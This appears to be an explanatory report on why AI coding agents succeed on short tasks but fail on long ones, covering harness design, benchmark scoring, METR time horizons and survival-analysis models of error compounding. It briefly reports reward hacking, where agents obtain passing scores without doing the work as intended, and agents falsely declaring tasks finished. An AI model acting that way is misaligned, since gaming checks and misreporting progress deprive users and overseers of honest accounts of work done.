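# Why AI coding agents do well on short tasks and fail in varied ways on long ones

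## What is a coding agent, and what counts as a long task?

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A programmer gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, often a bug report, and the agent works on the program's files until it has a result to return. These agents finish many short programming tasks reliably. On longer tasks they fail more often and in more varied ways, and this decline is much easier to observe than to explain.

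A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore argues that a model becomes an agent only when other software gives it memory between calls and tools to act with. That software is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that they varied enormously in size. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has only about 100 lines of Python, which provide a loop, a single tool that runs commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and number of steps. Some developers, including Lynch (2026) in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, use "agent" to mean the harness alone. In this report, it always means the model and harness together.

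### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. The shop's programmer types the complaint into the coding agent. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the model. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and answers with more tokens.

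In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains that the answer is either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here the model requests a search of the code for the word "report". The harness runs the search, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The model then requests the file that calculates the date range, and the harness adds that too. Next, the model runs the existing tests, which all pass because none of them includes an order on the last day. The model writes a test that does, and the test fails. The model changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the date comparison and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its next answer contains only a message that the report now includes the missing orders, and the loop ends because there is no tool request.

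One action together with its result is a step, and the whole attempt, from instruction to final message, is a run. (Papers also call a run a "trajectory" or a "rollout".)

Nothing in this loop checks that the work is complete. The run ends when the model stops requesting tools, which can happen too early. Lynch recalls that the first coding agent he used, in February 2025, often declared a task finished when the work had barely begun.

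The loop also makes the prompt grow. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness has to replay the entire conversation every time. Search results from the first step are still in the prompt at the fortieth, even if they are no longer useful. But every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and Bolin notes that this limit covers both input and output. A run with hundreds of tool calls can reach it.

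Some harnesses stop the run at that point. Others use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary so the run can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold, though in an early version the user had to type a command. Compaction doesn't change the program's files, so the corrected date comparison would still be there, but the reason for the correction might be lost unless the summary or a comment in the code records it.

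An experiment in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. Lewis ran one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with identical weights on the same 169 bug-fixing tasks under two configurations of one harness, using a deliberately small context window of 20,480 tokens. The first configuration kept the full transcript and ended the run when the window was full. The second shortened older tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent was repeating itself. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 with the first to 72 with the second. The difference nearly vanished with a window of 262,144 tokens, so the result applies mainly to small windows. The second configuration also bundled several changes, and the comparison does not show which of them caused the improvement. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can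 also change an agent without a new model, by altering the available tools, the handling of context and the rule for stopping. A success rate therefore describes a particular pairing of model and harness, and is only a loose measure of the model itself.

### How evaluators score a run

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from automated tests. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks draw their tasks from the history of real open-source projects. In SWE-bench Verified, according to the research institute Epoch AI, the model receives the code as it stood before a fix and a description of the problem, and has to write a patch. Evaluators then run two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the fix and should now succeed, while the "pass-to-pass" tests succeeded before and should still do so. The agent does not see the tests that decide its score. For the sales report, a fail-to-pass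 test might place an order on 31 March and check that the March total includes it, while pass-to-pass tests would confirm that April's total had not changed.

The usual score is all or nothing. Lewis gives the example of a patch that repairs seven of ten target tests, yet the task still counts as unsolved. This matters a lot for long tasks, where an agent can do most of the work correctly and get the same zero as an agent that did none of it.

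Tests can also be wrong, so a failure on a benchmark is not always the agent's fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests require implementation details that are missing from the instructions, and so reject patches that work. Others barely test the requested feature and accept incomplete patches.

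Human review is a stricter standard than automated tests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which the project's maintainers accept or send back. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for how strict the reviewers were, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. Some rejections were about style and local conventions, while others were because the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents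 can do, because the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can, and the newest models dated from late 2025. Still, "success" in most published figures is a lower standard than acceptance by a maintainer.

### What "long" can mean

The most common measure of a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which an evaluator predicts that the agent will succeed at some stated rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can keep working, although people often mistake it for that. The human times also come mostly from contractors who had never seen the code before, so a "two-hour task" would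 take a new hire two hours and possibly take someone who maintains the program much less.

Another approach is to count actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the minimum number of effective actions an ideal agent needs to complete it. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions by this measure. A simple task is still short even if an agent spends 50 actions repeatedly failing at it. The definition is clear, but using it requires knowing the shortest way to complete the task, which is hard to know for a large piece of software.

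*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at how the work divides up. It counts the stages of a task that an evaluator can check separately and, as a second measure, the stages on the longest chain in which each depends on the one before. It also lists two other meanings of "long task", the duration of the agent's run and the amount of earlier text in the model's context. Both depend heavily on the agent, because one that retries and wanders will produce a long run and a very full context window from a short task.

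Their main example compares one hundred independent renames with a single migration. Renaming a hundred variables is a lot of work, but it has almost no structure. A mistake in one rename does not affect the others, and one well-written command might do them all. The migration has only four stages, one for each layer of the program, but each stage builds on the last. Suppose that a company wants to store its customers' surnames separately from their given names. It has to change the database schema, which defines what each record contains, then the storage code that reads and writes the records, then the API, the interface through which other programs request the data, and finally the client, the part that the customer sees. If the new schema has no place for people with only one name, the storage code and the API will inherit the omission, and it may go unnoticed until a customer cannot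 get past a form.

| Meaning of "long" | One hundred renames | Four-layer migration |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Perhaps an afternoon by hand | Perhaps the same afternoon |
| Minimum number of actions | Possibly one, with a suitable command | Several, with checks between layers |
| Checkable stages | 100 | 4 |
| Longest dependency chain | 1 | 4 |
| Duration of the run | Depends on the agent's method | Depends on how often it must backtrack |
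| Accumulated text | Little with one command, much if done one at a time | Grows with every file and test log |

Under METR's definition, the renames are not a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In practice the distinction is less sharp. Peng and colleagues observe that the steps of repetitive work can become dependent on one another as an agent carries them out, because they share a context window. An agent that makes its renames one by one in a single run starts the ninetieth with the record of the previous eighty-nine in its prompt.

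They also object to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ in the number of stages, in how deeply those stages depend on each other, and in how quickly a test will reveal a mistake. Statistical evidence also supports this objection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose at a fairly even rate outside that range. It therefore increases much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases in length.

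### Two claims about a plateau

People who work with coding agents often describe a plateau followed by failure. The phrase can carry two claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim, which compares tasks of different lengths, is that agents succeed at a high and steady rate up to some length, after which the rate drops. Wang and colleagues describe an extreme version from robotics, in which an agent reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely once the task needs three moves in sequence. They tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, but not on software development, so the pattern may not carry over to coding agents. Fithian's flat stretch is more relevant to coding. Plotted against human working time, an agent's success rate would look level from 2 minutes to 30 and then begin to fall, because a 30-minute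 task is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Whether there is a plateau can therefore depend on which of the six meanings of length is plotted.

The other claim is that, within a single run, the agent makes good progress early and then stalls, repeating earlier steps or breaking things that already worked. Lewis shows part of such a stall in a task from Django, a widely used web framework. At step 32, the harness detected that the agent had repeated a request with the same arguments after seven steps, with no edit to the source code. At the next step, it prompted the agent to change its approach.

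Success rates across tasks cannot settle the second claim, because they record only each run's final result. A run that went wrong in its first minute counts the same as one that failed at the end. Success could drop on longer tasks even if agents never stalled, because more required steps mean more chances for an ordinary mistake (an effect called error compounding). To see whether a run deteriorates, researchers need to examine the run itself, or compare how agents do the same piece of work from a fresh start and in the middle of a longer job. Peng and colleagues cite one benchmark that makes this comparison, SWE-Milestone. Agents scored about 80% or more when they began each milestone of a project from a clean, correct copy of the code, but the best score was 38% when they had to keep building on one continuous codebase. Peng and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable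 until someone works out what the separate scores predict for the whole sequence. The gap is still large enough to make the second claim worth testing separately.

Both claims are compatible with continued progress from one generation of models to the next. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The benchmark's broken tasks make the exact level doubtful, but they can hardly account for a rise that large. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The growth is uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in the same METR update were weaker at work that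 calls for judgment than at coding. The task length at which agents begin to fail keeps changing, so a result from early 2025 may describe a limit that agents have since passed.

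## How long a task can coding agents finish today?

The best public models can now finish self-contained programming tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, if a computer can grade the result. When OpenAI researchers give agents pieces of their ordinary work, the agents finish a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures date from November 2026. They differ partly because the tasks are different and partly because each organisation measures time and success differently.

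### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. METR sets the task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

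METR next picks a harness for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in a larger set. Software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended, and correct the scores where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success can be written as

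p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose h is eight hours and b is 1. The agent should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, the length at which the curve crosses 80%. An agent can have a horizon of a full working day by one standard and a quarter of that by the other.

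A 50% chance of success might mean that the agent can do half of all tasks of that length, or that it succeeds half the time at each one. METR says the truth is somewhere in between, and gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running the agent again would help with only some failures.

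METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work. Its tasks come from three technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and much worse in follow-up work, where the whole result was evaluated instead of being scored by an algorithm.

### From two seconds to a working week

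*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models at the time, reached about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. METR (2025) wrote in its announcement of the paper that one reason to look at length was that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

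In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
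| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The recalculation raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. It also made progress look faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. METR concluded that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

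The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In January, she forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do most of its tasks. When an agent rarely fails, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) noted that no task was longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often left estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above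 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Longer tasks are hard to make. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark, noted that collecting even an incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. The commenter added that most jobs that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. A benchmark limited to self-contained tasks may therefore become less typical of real work as its tasks get longer.

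METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, crediting them to The Information, a technology news site. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier estimates fairly well. Going from about five hours, for Opus 4.5, to a 40-hour week takes almost three doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came out less than a year after Opus 4.5. Forty hours was also the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so progress was close to the fast end of what she expected.

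Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, because few people have been timed on tasks that long. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too. For now, the pace of improvement is better established than the claim that the limit is a week rather than two days or two weeks.

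Recent doublings are also more impressive than earlier ones. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models were crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty stays flat as tasks get longer. Since then, every doubling has taken them into harder tasks.

### Where the work needs judgment

In one of the update's open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

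A likely reason models do worse here than at coding is that they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well when software can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. Programming includes both kinds of work. A test can check whether a sales report includes the last day of the month, but not whether the team should have built the report as a separate service.

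### Results from real work

OpenAI has published two reports this year on how its researchers use coding agents. In the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate.

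The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November and includes success rates. Without anyone intervening, agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that were estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% figure was the most widely quoted, and The Rundown AI based a headline on it, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

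Agents' success varies widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Checking on a training run mostly means reading logs and noticing when something looks wrong, whereas inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a lot of other code. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the quality of agents' code, so some work counted as finished may still need tidying.

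These rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, which are not a fair sample of the company's work. Researchers who expect an agent to fail will probably do the task themselves, which makes the success rate look better than it would across all tasks. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If that continued into the autumn, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

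Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the tasks itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a collection of jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its own people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October, each with an average of 65% of the points on the scoring rubric. When Epoch tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

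A research plan can earn most of the available points and still be one that a manager would send back, so a score of 65% here does not mean that a model finished 65% of the tasks. The jobs are only partly about programming, which makes the test better evidence about office work in general than about coding agents. Still, it shows that two models at the top of Epoch's combined ranking of benchmark results can fall below the level the institute expects of its staff.

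Benchmarks made only of code can show a similar gap. FeatureBench, from early 2026, tests whether agents can build whole features in existing projects, while SWE-bench tests whether they can fix single issues. Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 74% of the single-issue tasks and about 11% of the features. METR estimated the same model's horizon at more than five hours on its own programming tasks. That result did not carry over to FeatureBench, although software graded both sets of tasks. Newer models have much longer horizons, so the 11% doesn't show what agents can do at the end of 2026.

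### The dispute over benchmark and workplace horizons

The investor and author Ramez Naam has made the strongest claim about this gap. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google at the 80% success level. Faisal gives Naam's workplace figures as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for models comparable to OpenAI's and six hours for those comparable to Google's, which are 33 and 41 times longer than the workplace figures. He argues that benchmarks need tasks whose success can be checked mechanically, which selects for clear-cut work, and that forecasters have then treated the results as a guide to work in general. He does not accuse METR of measuring badly.

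Naam derived the benchmark horizons in these ratios from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. He converted that score into a METR-style horizon, so none of these horizons is a direct measurement by METR. The criticisms he responds to include that the index may be the wrong measure for this and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. On Anthropic, he replies that the company has not released data of similar quality, and he criticises it for that.

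Part of the gap may also come from measuring the same work on two scales. METR times newcomers to a project, so it says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Someone at OpenAI estimating a task's length is presumably thinking of a colleague who already knows the code. A job that takes that colleague 16 minutes might take a newcomer two hours, most of it spent finding the right file and learning why it looks the way it does. Like the newcomer, the agent often lacks the conversations and unwritten knowledge that the colleague relies on. That makes real work harder for the agent, but it is a different problem from being unable to handle long tasks.

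Definitions of success also differ. METR counts a run as successful if it passes an automatic check. OpenAI's 46% covers tasks that agents finished without intervention, so it would presumably exclude a run that saved a researcher three hours but needed one sentence of correction.

Some tasks may also be impossible, a criticism Naam says he has received, and this matters a lot at the 80% level. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to make a training run 20% faster when no such speed-up exists. METR removes broken tasks from its collection when it finds them, but nobody does this for ordinary work. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two. If 15% of the tasks people gave it, at every length, were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. It succeeds that often only on tasks of 30 minutes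 or less, so its 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall from eight hours to 5.6. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

OpenAI's own numbers are consistent with a smaller gap between its horizon and METR's at 50% success than at 80%. On the simple curve above, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at around two and a half hours. If METR's working week is a 50% horizon, like its earlier headline figures, it is about 16 times longer. That is about half the 33-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI at 80%. The same curve would put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 40 minutes, but Naam's figure is 16 minutes, so agents seem to fail many of OpenAI's short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

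A constant share of impossible tasks cannot explain Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening. He bases this claim on OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. A constant share would lower the workplace horizon without slowing its growth, because if h doubles in the formula, both horizons double, with or without the 15%. Growth may have been slower because researchers started to delegate harder work, or because training improved agents mainly at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

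Progress looks faster at the 50% level. On the same curve, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the workplace horizon nearly tripled between March and November, doubling about every five months. This rough estimate relies on two published percentages and assumes that the mix of delegated tasks stayed the same. The pace is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Agents at OpenAI may therefore have become much better at tasks that take a few hours while remaining unreliable at some that take a few minutes.

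## Does success fall suddenly or gradually as tasks get longer?

The average success rate of coding agents across many tasks falls gradually as tasks get longer. On a single task, however, an agent tends to succeed on nearly every attempt or almost none. Both patterns can arise from ordinary errors adding up, so neither proves that agents get worse as they work.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task needs n steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability p × p and the first three with probability p × p × p, so it completes the whole task with probability

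p^n

Here p is the agent's step reliability. Success falls as n grows, even though every step is equally hard and the agent works as well at the end as at the beginning.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of ten-step tasks, half of 69-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes half of 693-step tasks. Someone watching the agent take a few steps would probably not notice the difference, even though it can now do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

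| Steps needed | Success at 99% step reliability | Success at 99.9% step reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 37% |

The lengths in the table roughly triple from one row to the next, so they are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, the 99% agent's success rate appears to hold steady up to about ten steps and then drop sharply between 30 and 300. On an ordinary axis, where every step takes up the same space, the curve is steepest at the start. Each early step lowers the success rate by about one percentage point, while the hundredth lowers it by less than 0.4 of a point. METR plots task length on a logarithmic axis, which suits tasks that range from a second to 30 hours. So people who say that agents are reliable up to some length and hopeless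 beyond it may be describing a constant chance of failure per step that compounds.

Real coding agents can also fix some of their mistakes, for example when a failing test exposes one. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its success rate follows the 99.9% column. In this simple arithmetic, better tests can help an agent finish longer tasks as much as a better model can.

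### A half-life for agents

Evaluators usually know how long a task takes a person, but not how many steps it requires. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord therefore restated compounding in terms of human time. He drew on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, which here means the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has happened so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard is the same for each minute that a person would need to do the task.

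A constant hazard gives success the same curve as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which under this formula is also its half-life. The formula is another way of writing p^n. If each minute of human work contains one step and the agent gets 99% of steps right, h is 69 minutes.

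The model also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't extend it to two days by doing one day's work after another. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, even if it is no worse on Tuesday.

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon according to the formula (log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.322). Three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Higher required success rates shorten the horizon much more: the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks could therefore complete 99% of tasks only if they took a person seven minutes or less.

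Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own. Under this curve, halving the hazard doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons. That explains why the two had been growing at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

People's results fit a constant hazard less well. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard predicts they would complete about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the human curve may decline slowly only because it pools people of different ability.

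### Why the measured decline is more gradual

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a ratio of four to six. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes with its 80% horizon of 15 minutes and judged the fourfold gap close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. But METR's whole range is above 3.1. This could still be due to chance, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and a quirk of those tasks could have raised every ratio.

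METR's own log-logistic curve, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), can fit a wider gap because its steepness, b, can vary. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^b equals 1/4, so the 50% horizon, h, is 4^(1/b) times as long as the 80% horizon. That ratio is 4 when b is 1 and 6 when b is about 0.77.

Zhao (2026) refitted this curve to METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The slopes imply a gap of about sixfold for Claude Opus 4.5 and tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6. On the Opus 4.6 curve, the agent succeeds at 90% of tasks that take a person 18 minutes and 50% of tasks that take 11 hours. Success falls gradually on this curve, since tasks must get 37 times longer for it to drop from 90% to 50%, compared with less than seven times longer under the half-life model.

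Part of the curve's shallowness comes from the fitting method. In its March analysis, METR explained that the log-logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To demonstrate this, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to less than five.

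Errors in the human times also make the decline look more gradual. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If an agent could do every task up to four hours long and none longer, its measured success rate would still fall gradually around four hours, because METR would have recorded some five-hour tasks as three-hour tasks and some three-hour tasks as five-hour ones. When METR tried to correct for these errors, the gap for Opus 4.6 narrowed to about sixfold, but the correction is very uncertain.

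METR also tested how well its curve and several others, including some with no fixed shape, predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Most did about equally well. Log-logistic curves with one slope for all agents predicted best, which suggests that much of the difference between Opus 4.5's gap and Opus 4.6's is noise.

The 80% horizon can also mislead. METR (2026) warned in January that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes shallower. The present data can't support an estimate of a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

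### Does the hazard decline during a task?

Success could also decline more slowly than the half-life model predicts because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. This is plausible for programming. An agent that misreads a bug report at the start will fail, but once it has found the right file and reproduced the bug, it may have finished the riskiest steps.

Gus Hamilton tested the idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step in survival analysis after a constant hazard. It can be written as

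S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. At that value, an agent eight hours into a task is less than half as likely to make a fatal error in the next minute as it was after one hour.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The better fit alone was not decisive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but roughly the same k. People had a k of about 0.37, so they would do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on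 very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Human time for the task | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
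| 32 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

A three-point difference on five-minute tasks matters because it means a failure rate of 4% instead of 1%. Ord notes that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic fit does. The log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance. The length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability is therefore uncertain by a factor of 20.

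In November, Zhao showed that these fits don't imply a declining hazard. A horizon curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than tracking a single task from beginning to end.

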